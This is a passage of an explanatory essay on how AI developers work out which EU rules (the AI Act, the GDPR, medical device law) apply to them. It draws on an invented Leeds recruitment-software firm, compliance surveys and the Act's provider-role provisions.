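# How AI developers learn which rules apply to them, and where that fails

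## What a developer must work out before any rule applies

Much of European technology law relies on self-classification, in which the developer of a product, rather than a public authority, first decides whether a law covers the product and how heavy the resulting duties are. An authority may review that decision later, but the developer's judgement is usually the only one when the product goes on sale.

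Take an invented firm of eight people in Leeds. It sells software that reads CVs and gives recruiters a ranked shortlist. The firm did not train the language model inside the product. It rents access to one from a large AI company and adds its own instructions, a scoring method and a web page with its name at the top. Its customers are recruitment agencies, a few of them in Ireland and the Netherlands, and nobody on the staff is a lawyer. Before the firm owes anything under the heaviest part of the EU's AI Act, it has to answer roughly these questions:

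1. Does EU law reach a firm in Leeds at all?
2. Is the software an "AI system" in the legal sense?
3. Does an exclusion apply, such as the one for scientific research or the one for some open-source software?
4. Who holds which legal role: the firm, the company that made the model, or the agency that uses the shortlist?
5. What is the product for, according to the firm's own manuals and advertising?
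6. Is that use illegal outright?
7. Is the software part of a product that already has safety rules, such as a lift or a medical device?
8. Is the use on the Act's list of sensitive uses and, if it is, does an exemption release this particular tool?
9. Did the software go on sale early enough for a transitional rule to apply?

Most of these follow the checklist in the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*. *Self-Service or Not* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2025) turns the AI Act into a tree of eleven questions for staff at a large industrial company. Neither version includes a question about the firm's role. Both also depend on someone at the firm having heard of the Act and looked for help.

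The main difficulty for a firm the size of the Leeds one is finding the right pages. Once it has them, the answers are fairly clear. The firm is the provider because it sells the system under its own name, and the agencies are deployers because they use it in their work. The first example of a high-risk system in the European Commission's *Employment* guidance is a tool that ranks applicants for recruiters.

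### The three laws

Three EU laws leave this first judgement largely to the developer, and the Leeds firm sits differently under each.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, governs the handling of personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. Whoever decides why and how to use the data is the controller and has most of the duties, while a processor handles data on the controller's behalf. The GDPR has no separate set of rules for AI. In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission ruled out adding AI requirements to data protection law because it considered that law technology-neutral. CVs are personal data, so data protection law applies to the firm from its first customer. The firm is probably the agency's processor, and is also a controller if it reuses the CVs to improve its scoring. Many of the GDPR's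 thresholds require judgement, such as whether a use of data is likely to bring a high risk to people, and the organisation itself has to decide whether they are met.

EU medical device law, chiefly the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, covers software as well as scalpels and implants. Whether software counts as a medical device depends mainly on the purpose its manufacturer states. An app that counts steps is not a medical device, but one offered for detecting an irregular heartbeat is. Detailed rules sort devices into classes, and an independent testing organisation, called a notified body, normally has to check any device above the lowest class before it is sold. This law does not apply to the CV tool.

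The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring. High-risk systems have heavy duties, chatbots and some other systems must meet transparency rules, and the rest have almost no duties. Providers of general-purpose AI models, like the one the Leeds firm rents, have separate duties. An amending law of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), they now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Schnitzer and colleagues compare the Act with the medical device rules, which also assign classes, and find the Act harder to interpret because it has little precedent, whereas the device rules grew out of decades of earlier practice.

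### The regulatory perimeter

Financial regulators call the line between what a law covers and what it doesn't the "regulatory perimeter". In the UK, Parliament and the government draw it, mainly through an order that lists regulated activities such as arranging, advising and dealing when they concern particular financial products. The *Perimeter report 2018/19* from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's main conduct regulator for finance, explains the term by reference to that order. The FCA's updates on the perimeter are useful well outside finance because they show the few ways legislators can draw such a line and how each goes wrong.

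Laws most often set out what they cover with a definition. The AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up text of the amended law). The Leeds product, which contains a language model, qualifies, but a CV filter that only looks for the word "welder" by a fixed rule may not. Definitions fail when readers can't tell what they cover. UK law has no complete definition of insurance, so courts decide contract by contract, and the FCA reports finding products sold as warranties or service contracts that it thinks are insurance. The AI Act relies on providers to judge whether their system is a "safety component", but the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*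 (2026), the Digital Omnibus, acknowledges that the original definition was not clear enough for them to tell.

Legislators can also list the uses a rule covers. The AI Act lists eight areas, from biometrics to the administration of justice. Its employment entry, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, includes systems that filter job applications and evaluate candidates. A list is easier to read than a definition, but it also covers trivial tools within a listed area, so Article 6(3) exempts systems in a listed use that pose no significant risk.

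A third approach draws the line by intended purpose, which the AI Act takes from the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents. Two products with identical code can then fall on opposite sides. Under the FCA's March 2026 update, a person who asks a general chatbot about investments is not receiving regulated advice, but a language model that a firm deploys specifically to give financial advice probably falls within the regulatory perimeter. Similarly, the model rented by the Leeds firm has no hiring purpose until the firm gives it one.

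Numerical thresholds seem to be the clearest way to set a rule's scope. UK regulation of business lending covers only loans under £25,000 to sole traders, partnerships of two or three people and other unincorporated bodies. A lender can easily avoid the rules, however, by offering £25,100. In the AI Act, company size mostly affects how heavy a duty is. For instance, all small and medium-sized firms may now meet the quality management requirement in a simplified way.

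Finally, a developer must work out the Act's territorial reach. The Act binds providers that put a system on the EU market, wherever they are based, and it also binds providers and deployers outside the EU when the system's output is used inside it. Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* notes that a US or UK company whose recruitment tool assesses candidates in the EU may be directly subject to the rules. A founder in Leeds who assumes the Act can't apply because of Brexit will answer question 1 incorrectly and never get to question 2.

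These devices also depend on one another, which a checklist can hide. The Act leaves out an AI system that its developer gives away under an open-source licence, but not if the system is high-risk, banned or subject to the transparency rules. So the developer of an open-source system has to classify it under the Act's own rules to find out whether the Act applies. If the Leeds firm gave its ranking tool away under an open licence, the tool would still be high-risk and the Act would still apply.

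### Why the developer decides first

Licensing requires a firm to get an authority's approval before it sells. In UK finance, nobody may carry on a regulated activity without authorisation or an exemption, and FD Capital's *FCA Perimeter* notes that a breach is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. If hiring software were licensed this way, an official would examine the CV tool, classify it, and decide whether the firm could sell it.

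Licensing also begins with a private judgement, because a licensing authority sees only the firms that apply, and a firm applies only once it has concluded that it needs a licence. The sellers of those supposed warranties had apparently concluded that they did not. The advantage of licensing comes afterwards, because the authority examines each applicant and customers can easily spot an unlicensed firm by checking a public register.

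Under the AI Act, the Leeds firm makes two judgements that a licensing official would otherwise make or check. It decides that its product is high-risk, and then whether the product meets the high-risk requirements. For every listed area except biometrics, the European Commission's *Article 43* page sets out an internal control procedure that involves no notified body. In the Commission's *Recital 125*, the lawmakers explained why they left the second judgement to firms. They cited professional certifiers' existing experience in product safety and the different nature of the risks, and limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". This suggests that people who knew how to certify lifts and pressure vessels did not yet know how to certify fairness in hiring.

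Three practical considerations also count against requiring an authority's approval, and they apply even more strongly to classification than to conformity. An authority would have to examine a great deal of harmless software to find the high-risk software it needed to license. The cost would weigh most on small firms, and according to the preamble to the Digital Omnibus, most EU companies are small or medium-sized, the majority of them micro or small. A high-risk system also needs a fresh conformity assessment after any substantial modification, so a software firm that changes its product every few weeks could spend much of the year waiting for approval.

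Capacity has been a constraint. The Commission can move recruitment and the other listed uses to outside assessment, but it must first consider whether there are enough notified bodies. The Digital Omnibus cites delays in national conformity assessment frameworks as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. European standards bodies also missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and had published only one technical standard by October 2026. The EU struggled to set up outside checks for a minority of systems, so it could hardly have licensed all of them on the original timetable.

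None of this makes the developer a good judge, as critics pointed out early. In *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021) reviewed the draft Act and asked mainly for verifiable criteria in place of vague concepts and for stronger institutional safeguards around internal checks. The final Act has one such safeguard at the classification stage. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 6*, a provider that uses the exemption must write down its reasoning before sale, register the system and hand over the reasoning if an authority asks. These duties cover only systems in a listed use, so a firm that decides its product is not an AI system, or not in a listed use, does not have to record its reasoning or register the product. An authority then has no record to check.

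### From a rule to a changed product

Suppose a duty really does bind a developer. It changes the product only if four things happen in turn. The developer hears of the rule (H), identifies its own role correctly (R), puts the product in the correct class (C), and then acts on the result (A). The probability that all four happen is

P(H, R, C, A) = P(H) × P(R | H) × P(C | H, R) × P(A | H, R, C)

where the bar means "given that". Each factor is the share of developers who pass a step among those who passed every earlier one. With figures chosen purely for illustration, 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 0.40. No single step in that example looks like a disaster, and still only four in ten developers end up doing what the law requires.

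In the same calculation with 1,000 developers, about 200 never hear of the rule. Another 160 hear of it but get their role wrong, perhaps because they assume the model's maker is responsible. Then 192 put the product in the wrong class, and about 45 get everything right but do nothing. Of the 597 who fail, 552 do so before they have correctly worked out their obligations. If the remaining 448 all complied, the total would rise only from 403 to 448, whereas perfect classification at the third step would raise it to 576. If real figures are similar, heavier fines for known breaches would achieve less than help with classification, except to the extent that fines also frighten people into reading the law.

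The formula is an identity, so it holds even if the steps are not independent, but it requires conditional figures, which are hard to get. A survey of awareness covers firms in general, while a classification test covers people who agreed to take it and are likely to be better informed. Multiplying the two results gives a rough estimate that is probably optimistic for firms that nobody surveys.

The chain does not capture developers who have never heard of the rule but do what it requires anyway, because a customer insisted on bias testing or because they are careful. The figure of 0.40 therefore measures the effect of the duty and may understate good conduct. The chain also does not capture developers who wrongly conclude that they are covered and spend money on duties they do not owe. It counts every developer equally, but a few may cause most of the harm, which is the reason to measure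 coverage by risk as well.

### Unaware, mistaken and strategic misclassification

Developers can wrongly treat themselves as outside a rule in three ways. In unaware misclassification, the developer does not know about the rule and so never asks whether it applies. Examples are the Leeds founder who has never heard of the AI Act and a founder who has heard of it but believes it covers only companies that train large models. In mistaken misclassification, the developer asks and gets the answer wrong in good faith. The Commission's guidance exempts a tool that organises CVs into a searchable database for recruiters but treats a tool that ranks applicants as high-risk. An honest developer whose product organises CVs and also puts the "most relevant" ones at the top of the screen could wrongly conclude that it is exempt. In strategic misclassification, the developer chooses a reading because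 it avoids the duty, for example by keeping the ranking in the product and calling it sorting in the manual.

A firm that actually removes the ranking has changed its product rather than misclassified it, and the lawmakers may have hoped for that change.

FD Capital describes something close to this division among businesses near the UK financial perimeter, which get there through deliberate product design, rapid growth or genuine uncertainty. Growth is a useful addition because a new feature can make a correct classification wrong within months. Finance also has an example of strategic self-assessment, though among investors rather than developers. UK rules let people certify themselves as wealthy or sophisticated investors, which exempts the promotions they receive from the FCA's rules. The FCA reports that consumers frequently over-certify, and wants to end self-certification and make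 firms verify who is eligible. Some of these investors surely misjudge themselves honestly, but the case shows how self-assessment can become less accurate when one answer gives people access to something they want.

It is hard to tell from outside whether a developer that doesn't follow a rule is unaware of it, mistaken about whether it applies, or strategically avoiding it. A mistaken developer and a strategic one may file the same reasoning, and an unaware one files nothing, much like a developer that has correctly concluded it has no obligations. They still need different remedies. Publicity can reach unaware developers, and clearer definitions help mistaken ones. Clearer definitions do less about strategic developers, who may use them to see exactly which words to leave out of the manual.

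## How small firms hear about a rule: GDPR and the AI Act

The AI Act is so new that there is little evidence on how developers find out about it, so the best evidence comes from older rules. Food hygiene law is especially useful because researchers have visited small businesses and compared what owners believed the law required with what happened in the kitchen. The GDPR is a closer parallel to the AI Act. It has applied to small firms since 2018, they mostly have to work out for themselves what it requires, and the UK, which kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, has surveyed them about it repeatedly.

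### Waiting for the inspector

Yapp and Fairman (2006), in *Factors affecting food safety compliance within small and medium-sized enterprises*, studied around 80 catering businesses in England and Wales. They read each firm's record at the local council, taped an interview with the owner and then checked the premises, so the findings don't rest on the owner's word alone.

Owners and officials meant different things by compliance. Officials expected businesses to keep finding the rules, working out what they meant for their own kitchens, making any changes needed and checking again later. Owners thought it meant finishing the jobs the inspector had listed at the last visit. More than two thirds of the businesses relied on outsiders, usually the council's food inspector, to find and interpret the relevant rules. Inspectors' guidance was not always consistent. One bakery owner recalled an inspector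 asking for flyscreens on all the windows, but there were still none at the next inspection and nobody mentioned it. Belinda Davies describes the same split in Australia, where councils expect continuous adherence to food law and businesses think of compliance as obeying the regulator.

The study's closest parallel to self-classification is a duty called hazard analysis. Regulations of 1995 required each food business to work out which steps in its own operation could make food unsafe, and to control them. A quarter of the businesses had never heard of this duty. A third of the rest, or roughly one business in four overall, had a written analysis, though the law did not require it to be in writing. Only about half of those, or one in eight overall, had ever reviewed it. All the firms with a written analysis had help from the inspector or a paid consultant, and the inspectors often supplied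 a checklist. Owners then saw the analysis as the inspector's plan, and were following instructions instead of assessing their own operations.

Some of the caterers also did not realise that they handled "high-risk" foods, so they thought the temperature rules were irrelevant to them and had little interest in following them. A developer who doesn't realise that a hiring tool is high-risk is in much the same position.

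Yapp and Fairman used a standard division between firms that calculate whether breaking the law pays, firms that object to the law on principle, and firms too disorganised or ill-informed to follow it. They found few firms of the first kind, if any. Most businesses belonged to the ill-informed group and often did not know that they were breaking the law, which corresponds to unaware and mistaken misclassification. However, 83% of the businesses distrusted the rules or the inspectors enough to ignore some requirement deliberately. Yapp and Fairman reply that the objections mostly came from a poor grasp of food safety, and that owners who had been to seminars or had advisory visits followed more of the rules. That is plausible, but better-run businesses are also more likely to attend seminars, so it's hard to say how much the teaching itself achieved.

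Ignorance of the law is common well beyond catering. *Do People Know the Law?* (Benjamin van Rooij, 2021) reviewed research on legal knowledge in areas including employment, family affairs, criminal justice and health care, and found that professionals as well as the general public often misunderstood the law or did not know it. It also found that people tend to assume that the law matches their own norms. One publican in the hygiene study thought a finger was the best test of food temperature. A founder who has tested a CV tool for bias and considers it fair may likewise never wonder whether it also needs technical documents, registration and a conformity assessment.

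Van Rooij's review also questions the idea that compliance is a linear process from hearing of a rule to acting on it. Regulatory Frontlines' *Brief book review* (2021) highlights his warning that the link between legal knowledge and compliance is less simple than it seems. In an earlier lecture, *Homo Juridicus* (2020), he argued that people do not decide about compliance individually but respond to others. The caterers' behaviour supports this. An owner who replaces a cracked floor because an inspector said so has acted without reading or interpreting the rule. The probability P(H, R, C, A) excludes such owners, and there may be many of them where inspectors visit regularly.

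Firms get no regular visits of this kind under the AI Act, because most providers in the listed areas check their own systems. Official helpdesks exist, but a firm has to suspect that it has a question before it contacts one. The Act therefore depends on firms noticing their own questions, which small caterers left to somebody else, and small software firms may do the same.

### What firms knew about the GDPR

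Surveys mostly measure whether firms have heard of a law. A firm can have heard of a law without knowing that it applies to the firm, and can know that it applies without having changed anything.

The earliest good figures come from the *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2018* (2018), which the UK's Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport commissioned. Between October and December 2017, about six months before the GDPR applied, interviewers asked 1,519 businesses whether they had heard of it. Anyone who had seen the initials in a headline could say yes, and 38% did. The share was 31% among firms with two to nine employees, 49% among those with ten to 49, 66% among medium-sized firms and 80% among large ones. In finance and insurance, 79% of firms had heard of the GDPR, compared with 25% in construction. The sample left out sole traders, who would presumably have lowered the average.

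DCMS then asked the firms that had heard of the law whether they had changed how they operated because of it, and 27% had. Multiplying that by the share of firms that had heard of the law gives about 10% of all businesses. The same calculation gives 32% for medium-sized firms and 44% for large ones. DCMS did not ask whether firms thought the GDPR covered them. Of the 73% that had changed nothing, some probably believed that it did not concern them, some were putting off changes until the spring, and some may already have had good practices in place under the older data protection law.

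After May 2018 the name GDPR was hard to miss, and surveyors began to ask how well firms knew the law. In November 2019 the Data & Marketing Association, a trade body, surveyed small and medium-sized businesses online, and 68% claimed a good or moderate awareness of the GDPR. Research Live's *DMA survey highlights gaps in SME GDPR knowledge and compliance* reports that the association then asked which kinds of business data the GDPR applies to, and the answers suggested that some of this confidence was misplaced.

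Five years later, organisations rated their own knowledge more highly in a survey for the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). The ICO's *Data Controller Study 2025* (2025) surveyed 2,320 organisations between November 2024 and January 2025, 72% of them sole traders. Of the organisations surveyed, 18% called themselves very familiar with data protection law and 60% fairly familiar. Organisations that decide how to use personal data have to register with the ICO, with some exemptions, but 25% did not know about this basic duty more than six years after the GDPR took effect. Nearly all of them could in principle come from the 21% who said they were unfamiliar with the law. A further 7% knew they had to register but had not, and 14% said they were exempt, based on their own reading of the exemptions.

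Awareness of the ICO seems to have stopped growing. In the ICO's study, 63% of organisations knew of the ICO and its work. The UK government's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* covered 4,450 businesses, interviewed between October 2025 and January 2026. Among those that handled digital data, 62% had heard of the ICO and knew what it was, 17% had heard only the name, and 21% had never heard of it. These figures had not changed since the 2024 survey.

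Awareness would probably be well above 62% if it could be measured by risk instead of by number of firms. In the ICO's study, 60% of organisations that held data on fewer than 100 people were aware of the regulator, compared with 90% of those that held data on more than 100,000. More than half of all organisations were in the smallest group. In the 2026 survey, 94% of finance and insurance businesses knew what the ICO was. In qualitative research by the UK government, businesses whose use of data was potentially high-risk all knew that they needed high standards of data protection, though not all of them knew the official guidance.

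But a firm's headcount is a poor guide to that risk. The ICO found that 11% of organisations with two to nine staff had handled data on more than 10,000 people in the past year. An eight-person firm whose software reads every job application its customers receive could easily be one of them.

The least believable answers concern what firms have done. In the 2026 survey, 46% of businesses that handled personal data said they had at least one full-time equivalent employee whose main job was data protection compliance. Among businesses with up to nine employees, only 47% said they had no such employee. Taken literally, this would mean that about half of Britain's smallest employers have a dedicated data protection officer, which seems unlikely. The respondents were probably counting themselves. The ICO had the same problem in the first year of its study, when sole traders reported that between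 two and nine employees were responsible for compliance.

Answers about particular measures also change sharply between survey rounds. The share of businesses that had written or updated a privacy notice in the past year fell from 18% in the 2024 round to 4% in the 2026 one, while the share that had sought legal advice rose from 5% to 16%. New data protection legislation in 2025 might explain some of the rise in legal advice, but it can hardly explain the fall in privacy notices as well.

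### Firms that misjudge whether the law covers them

The most basic mistake a firm can make about whether data protection law applies to it is to believe it holds no personal data. This is common enough that DCMS planned for it in the *UK Business Data Survey 2021*, adding a screening step for firms that say they use no data when they do. Interviewers read out a definition that gave staff and customer names and addresses as examples, and told respondents that every business uses data in some form. Without that prompt, some firms would have dropped out of the survey because they thought it had nothing to do with them, and they might ignore the law for the same reason.

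The error has several sources, including data about the firm's own staff. In the 2026 survey, 79% of businesses with employees said they held digital data about them, and only 75% of those with up to nine employees did. Some of the others keep paper records, but data protection law covers paper personnel files too. Websites are another source. Only 12% of businesses that had a website and handled personal data said they collected such data through cookies, the small files that a site stores on a visitor's device. Many simple sites have no need to, but the UK government thinks some firms don't know what their site collects because somebody else built it. Consistent with this, firms that leave their site entirely to an outside developer or platform make up 24% of all website owners but only 14% of those that report using cookies or similar tracking.

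Firms can also believe they have made data harmless when the GDPR still covers it. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, from which nobody can identify a person, but it does apply to pseudonymous data, where a code replaces the name and somebody could still identify the individual. If the Leeds firm swaps applicants' names for numbers and keeps the employment histories, the CVs are still personal data, because a list of employers and dates will often point to one person. The ICO had researchers interview 20 organisations about these techniques, along with AI, automated decisions and biometric recognition. The researchers found that understanding was low. Organisations had often reported using a technology in the survey when their practice did not match the ICO's definition or did not involve personal data.

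That result also matters for the AI Act. Some of those organisations presumably told the survey that they used AI when they did not, and others may have made the opposite mistake. Whether a product is an "AI system" is one of the first questions under the Act, and a firm that wrongly answers no will look no further.

Firms also mistake the kind of data they hold. The GDPR gives extra protection to "special category" data, which includes health, ethnic background and trade union membership. In the ICO's study, 23% of organisations said they processed sensitive data, and 65% of those named special category data, or about 15% of the total. In the 2024 round of the UK government's survey, the share was 7% of businesses that handled digital personal data. The two surveys differ in wording and in the organisations they cover, so the gap does not show that anyone answered wrongly. But both figures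 look low, because any employer that files sick notes holds health data.

The other common mistake is to confuse controllers with processors. Even the ICO's own study describes organisations that collect, process or store personal data as controllers, although a cloud hosting company, for example, stores personal data and is usually a processor. A small supplier that believes it is only a processor may reuse its customers' data, as the Leeds firm might to improve its scoring, without noticing that it now needs its own legal ground. A firm that wrongly believes it is a controller may make decisions that belong to its customer.

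What AI developers learned from the GDPR can mislead them about the AI Act. Under the GDPR, the recruitment agency has most of the duties for the CVs that the Leeds firm handles, but under the AI Act the firm has most of the duties. A founder who correctly learned in 2018 that the customer is the responsible party could reasonably assume the same about AI.

### Accountants, web agencies and customers' contracts

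If small firms seldom read the law and no inspector visits, they have to learn about rules from someone else. The UK government's *UKBDS 2024 Data protection policy qualitative research findings* (2025) gives the best account of who tells them. For this study, the research company Ipsos interviewed 80 businesses for up to an hour each between February and April 2024. Of these, 58 had fewer than ten employees.

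Smaller firms rarely turned to the ICO. They saw it as an enforcer rather than a source of advice, and some feared that asking a question would prompt the regulator to investigate them. The ICO's own figures show somewhat higher use. In the past year, 59% of the organisations that knew of it, or about 37% of all organisations, had used any of its materials or services. These firms learned about the law from people they already paid. When one small manufacturer received its first subject access request, in which a person asks for a copy of the data held on them, the owner didn't know what to do, searched Google and then called the accountant.

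IT suppliers mattered even more than accountants. Small firms bought data protection as part of a package with email, security and website management. One business with fewer than ten staff paid £120 a month to a supplier that ran its Microsoft software and audited its systems once a year. Web agencies wrote privacy notices and cookie policies for their clients, and trade bodies sent out sector-specific templates, which small firms usually trusted.

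Large customers also put pressure on firms. Some obtained certification under international standards because they could not bid for big contracts without it. Firms also acted after a cyber-attack on them or on a similar firm.

Ipsos interviewed 22 businesses about sending data abroad. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UKBDS 2024 international data transfer qualitative research findings* (2025) report that firms often used the proper legal tools because a contract required them to.

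Investors are a less certain channel. Yapp and Fairman reproduce 1995 figures on what pushed small UK firms to improve their environmental performance: 55% named legislation, 29% customers and 3% investors. Venture-funded AI startups probably have more attentive investors than most small firms did in the 1990s.

*The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026), a desk study of South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt, reports that contracts are already spreading the AI Act's requirements abroad. A supplier outside the Act's scope may still encounter them in a European customer's procurement questionnaire, warranties or audit clauses. This does not make the supplier subject to the Act, but the supplier may have to produce evidence on testing, data quality and human oversight to keep the customer.

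These channels are useful because they deliver finished things, such as a notice, a template or a clause to sign, which a firm can use without understanding the rule behind them. Many caterers managed this way too. It is harder to classify an AI system on a firm's behalf. A web agency can install the same cookie banner on 50 sites, but an accountant cannot say whether a CV tool ranks applicants or merely files them. The supplier of the underlying model may not know either. Okoro and Radeljić warn customers not to accept a vendor's classification without question, because the way a firm deploys or modifies a system can change its legal treatment.

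Information about a rule can also be out of date by the time it reaches a small firm. In a guide for affected companies, Okoro and Radeljić write that important high-risk requirements became applicable on 2 August 2026, although the Digital Omnibus had postponed them the month before. If specialists can miss such a change, so can the people who write a trade body's newsletter.

The channels reach some developers much better than others, depending on how well advised their customers are, which has little to do with how risky the product is. A firm that sells to banks will get a questionnaire from the bank's lawyers. The Leeds firm sells to recruitment agencies, which may know no more about the Act than it does, and a developer who gives software away has no customer's lawyer to hear from.

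### Readiness for AI law

The largest recent sample is British. In the 2026 survey 41% of businesses that handled digital data said that they used AI. Of these, 53% had at least heard of regulatory guidance on AI and 46% had not. Only 10% said that they understood what the guidance involved, against 40% of large businesses. Just 17% had any policy on AI, and 5% had a formal written one. (The survey's executive summary has this the wrong way round and gives 17% as the share without a policy.)

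These are mostly businesses that use ChatGPT or something like it, not developers. Only 6% of them used data to develop, train or improve AI or automated decision systems. The survey also asked about AI guidance in general, so a "yes" could refer to the EU's AI Act, the ICO's advice or a leaflet. Awareness of the ICO differs a good deal between sectors and is highest in finance, where firms hold a lot of sensitive information, but awareness of AI guidance hardly varied by sector. The GDPR figures offer some reassurance that the firms with the most at stake are also the best informed, but there is no such reassurance yet for AI.

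*From Obligation to Specification* (Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues, 2026) reports an online survey about the AI Act, run in February and March 2026. Its 15 respondents were mostly in German-speaking professional networks, and two thirds worked in organisations with at least 250 staff. Of the respondents, 93% rated the Act as at least rather important to their work. About two fifths felt confident in their knowledge of it, a third had basic knowledge and the rest knew less. One respondent's organisation had fully implemented and monitored its internal requirements. Nearly half of the respondents spent under ten hours a month working out and checking legal obligations of any kind.

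On a readiness scale from 0 to 100, the respondents who worked in high-risk contexts scored 40 and the others 60. This difference is only a hint, because there were 15 respondents and each person makes up almost 7% of the sample. High-risk projects may really be further behind. Or people who have studied the high-risk requirements may know how much is missing, while the others judge themselves by a less demanding standard, in which case the lower score reflects better knowledge. A self-assessment can't distinguish between these explanations.

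For *How Do Companies Manage the Environmental Sustainability of AI?*, a study of AI's environmental footprint, Sampatsing, Vos and colleagues (2025) interviewed 11 people at ten companies in the Netherlands. Ten of the 11 were either unfamiliar with the AI Act or had taken no specific measures to comply with it. Because that figure combines the two groups, it does not show that ten people had never heard of the Act. One of the ten talked about the Act's risk categories, and another said that the Act would bind the company but that the company could still ignore it for the rest of that year. The interviews took place between April and June 2024, before the Act entered into force. The interviewers opened with slides explaining the Act, so the study could not measure unprompted awareness.

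In the same interviews, participants also discussed the EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, which at the time applied according to company size. Of the seven whose companies it covered, six said their company complied and one did not know. This isn't a fair comparison with the AI Act, because the directive already applied and the Act did not. But the directive's scope was also easier to determine, since a company can look up its headcount but not whether its software is a safety component.

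Firms' own accounts of their readiness are limited evidence, partly because the firms that know least about a rule are the least likely to take part in the research. Lai and colleagues' questionnaire had 58 questions, and somebody who has never heard of the AI Act is unlikely to spend half an hour on it. The 80 British businesses that Ipsos interviewed had all agreed to further research, as 37% of the original sample did, and had all done something about data protection in the previous year.

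The figures also depend on who is asking. The ICO asked organisations about itself. The Data & Marketing Association represents an industry that relies on personal data. Lai and colleagues wanted to know whether practitioners would accept AI tools for checking compliance, and one of the researchers works for an IT services company. Sampatsing and colleagues recruited partly through the consultancy Accenture. None of this makes the figures wrong, but it affects which questions people ask and who hears about the survey.

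Yapp and Fairman avoided much of this problem by checking for themselves. Researchers could do the same for AI by examining a developer's product and deciding which class it belongs in before asking the developer. Until somebody does that on a large scale, admissions of ignorance deserve more trust than claims of readiness, because a firm gains little by telling an anonymous interviewer that it has never heard of a rule. An exception would be a survey by a trade body collecting evidence for a postponement. The finding that 46% of AI-using British businesses knew of no guidance is therefore more reliable than any readiness score. The true share is likely to be higher, because the worst-informed firms are probably also the ones that ignore surveys.

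## Who counts as the provider: open-source developers and people who modify models

A developer who has heard of the AI Act still has to work out which role the Act gives it. This is easy for a firm that writes its own software and sells it under its own name. But many AI firms rent a model, retrain one that somebody else published, resell a supplier's tool with a new logo, or give their work away on a public website. Any of these can affect who counts as the provider, and so who owes most of the duties.

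### How a customer or reseller becomes the provider

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25* page defines a provider as any person or organisation that develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, "whether for payment or free of charge". Someone who gives software away can therefore be a provider. Springlex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain* also defines two kinds of go-between. An importer is based in the EU and places on the market a system that carries the name of someone outside the EU. A distributor is anyone else in the supply chain who makes a system available in the EU. A Dutch software shop that brings the Leeds firm's CV tool into the EU under the Leeds firm's name is an importer.

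These roles can change after a system is sold. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the official text as amended in July 2026, lists three ways an importer, distributor, deployer or anyone else becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

The simplest is rebranding. If the Dutch shop replaces the Leeds firm's logo with its own, it becomes the provider, even if it changes nothing else. The two firms can still agree by contract that the Leeds firm will do the work required of the provider.

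A customer also becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system and the system remains high-risk. Roughly, a modification is substantial if it affects the system's compliance or purpose and the original provider did not plan for it in its conformity assessment. An agency that adjusts the scoring in the CV tool can't tell whether it has become the provider without knowing what the Leeds firm assessed, and it may never have seen the assessment.

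The third way to become a provider is to give a system that was not high-risk a purpose that makes it high-risk, and Article 25 expressly includes general-purpose systems here. Suppose the office manager of a recruitment agency sets up an ordinary chatbot with a standing instruction to score every applicant out of ten. On a plain reading, the agency has changed the chatbot's intended purpose, so it is now the provider of a high-risk system and must carry out a conformity assessment. An authority might hesitate to go that far over one employee's instructions. Still, this is the easiest of the three ways to miss, because nobody has sold anything or written any code, and the manager would probably say that the office just uses a chatbot.

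Once the role has moved, the original provider is no longer the provider of that system, but it has to help the new one. Since the July 2026 amendment, this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. The original provider does not have to help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. This is easy to add to the terms of use, so companies that sell general chatbots have every reason to do it. The recruitment agency would then have a provider's duties but no right under this rule to the documents it needs to meet them.

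Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and whoever supplies a model or component for it. The agreement must cover the information and technical access the provider needs. The Leeds firm is entitled to such an agreement with the company whose model it rents, but it seems unlikely that eight people could negotiate one with a supplier they pay by credit card. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, may publish voluntary template terms for these agreements, which would help if large suppliers accepted them.

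### What the open-source rules release and what they leave

Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists four provisions that reduce the burden on open-source developers. They cover different things, so a developer who has read about one can easily draw the wrong conclusion about another.

The exclusion in Article 2(12), which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* reproduces, applies to finished systems and depends on the system's class, so a free chatbot still has to make clear to people that they are talking to a machine. A free spam filter is outside the Act, but a commercial one has almost no duties either, so the exclusion mostly helps developers who would have had few duties anyway.

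People who publish free tools do not need a written agreement with every provider that uses them as components of a high-risk system, but this exemption does not cover general-purpose models. Read literally, the rule would require a research group that publishes an open model to have a written agreement with the Leeds firm if the firm downloaded the model for its CV tool, even though the group may not know the firm exists. The licence could perhaps serve as the agreement, but open-source licences usually disclaim any promise of help.

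The other two provisions, Articles 53(2) and 54(6), concern general-purpose models themselves. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 53* sets four main duties for a model's provider:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give information to firms that build on the model
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for owners who have opted out of data mining
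- publish a summary of the content used for training

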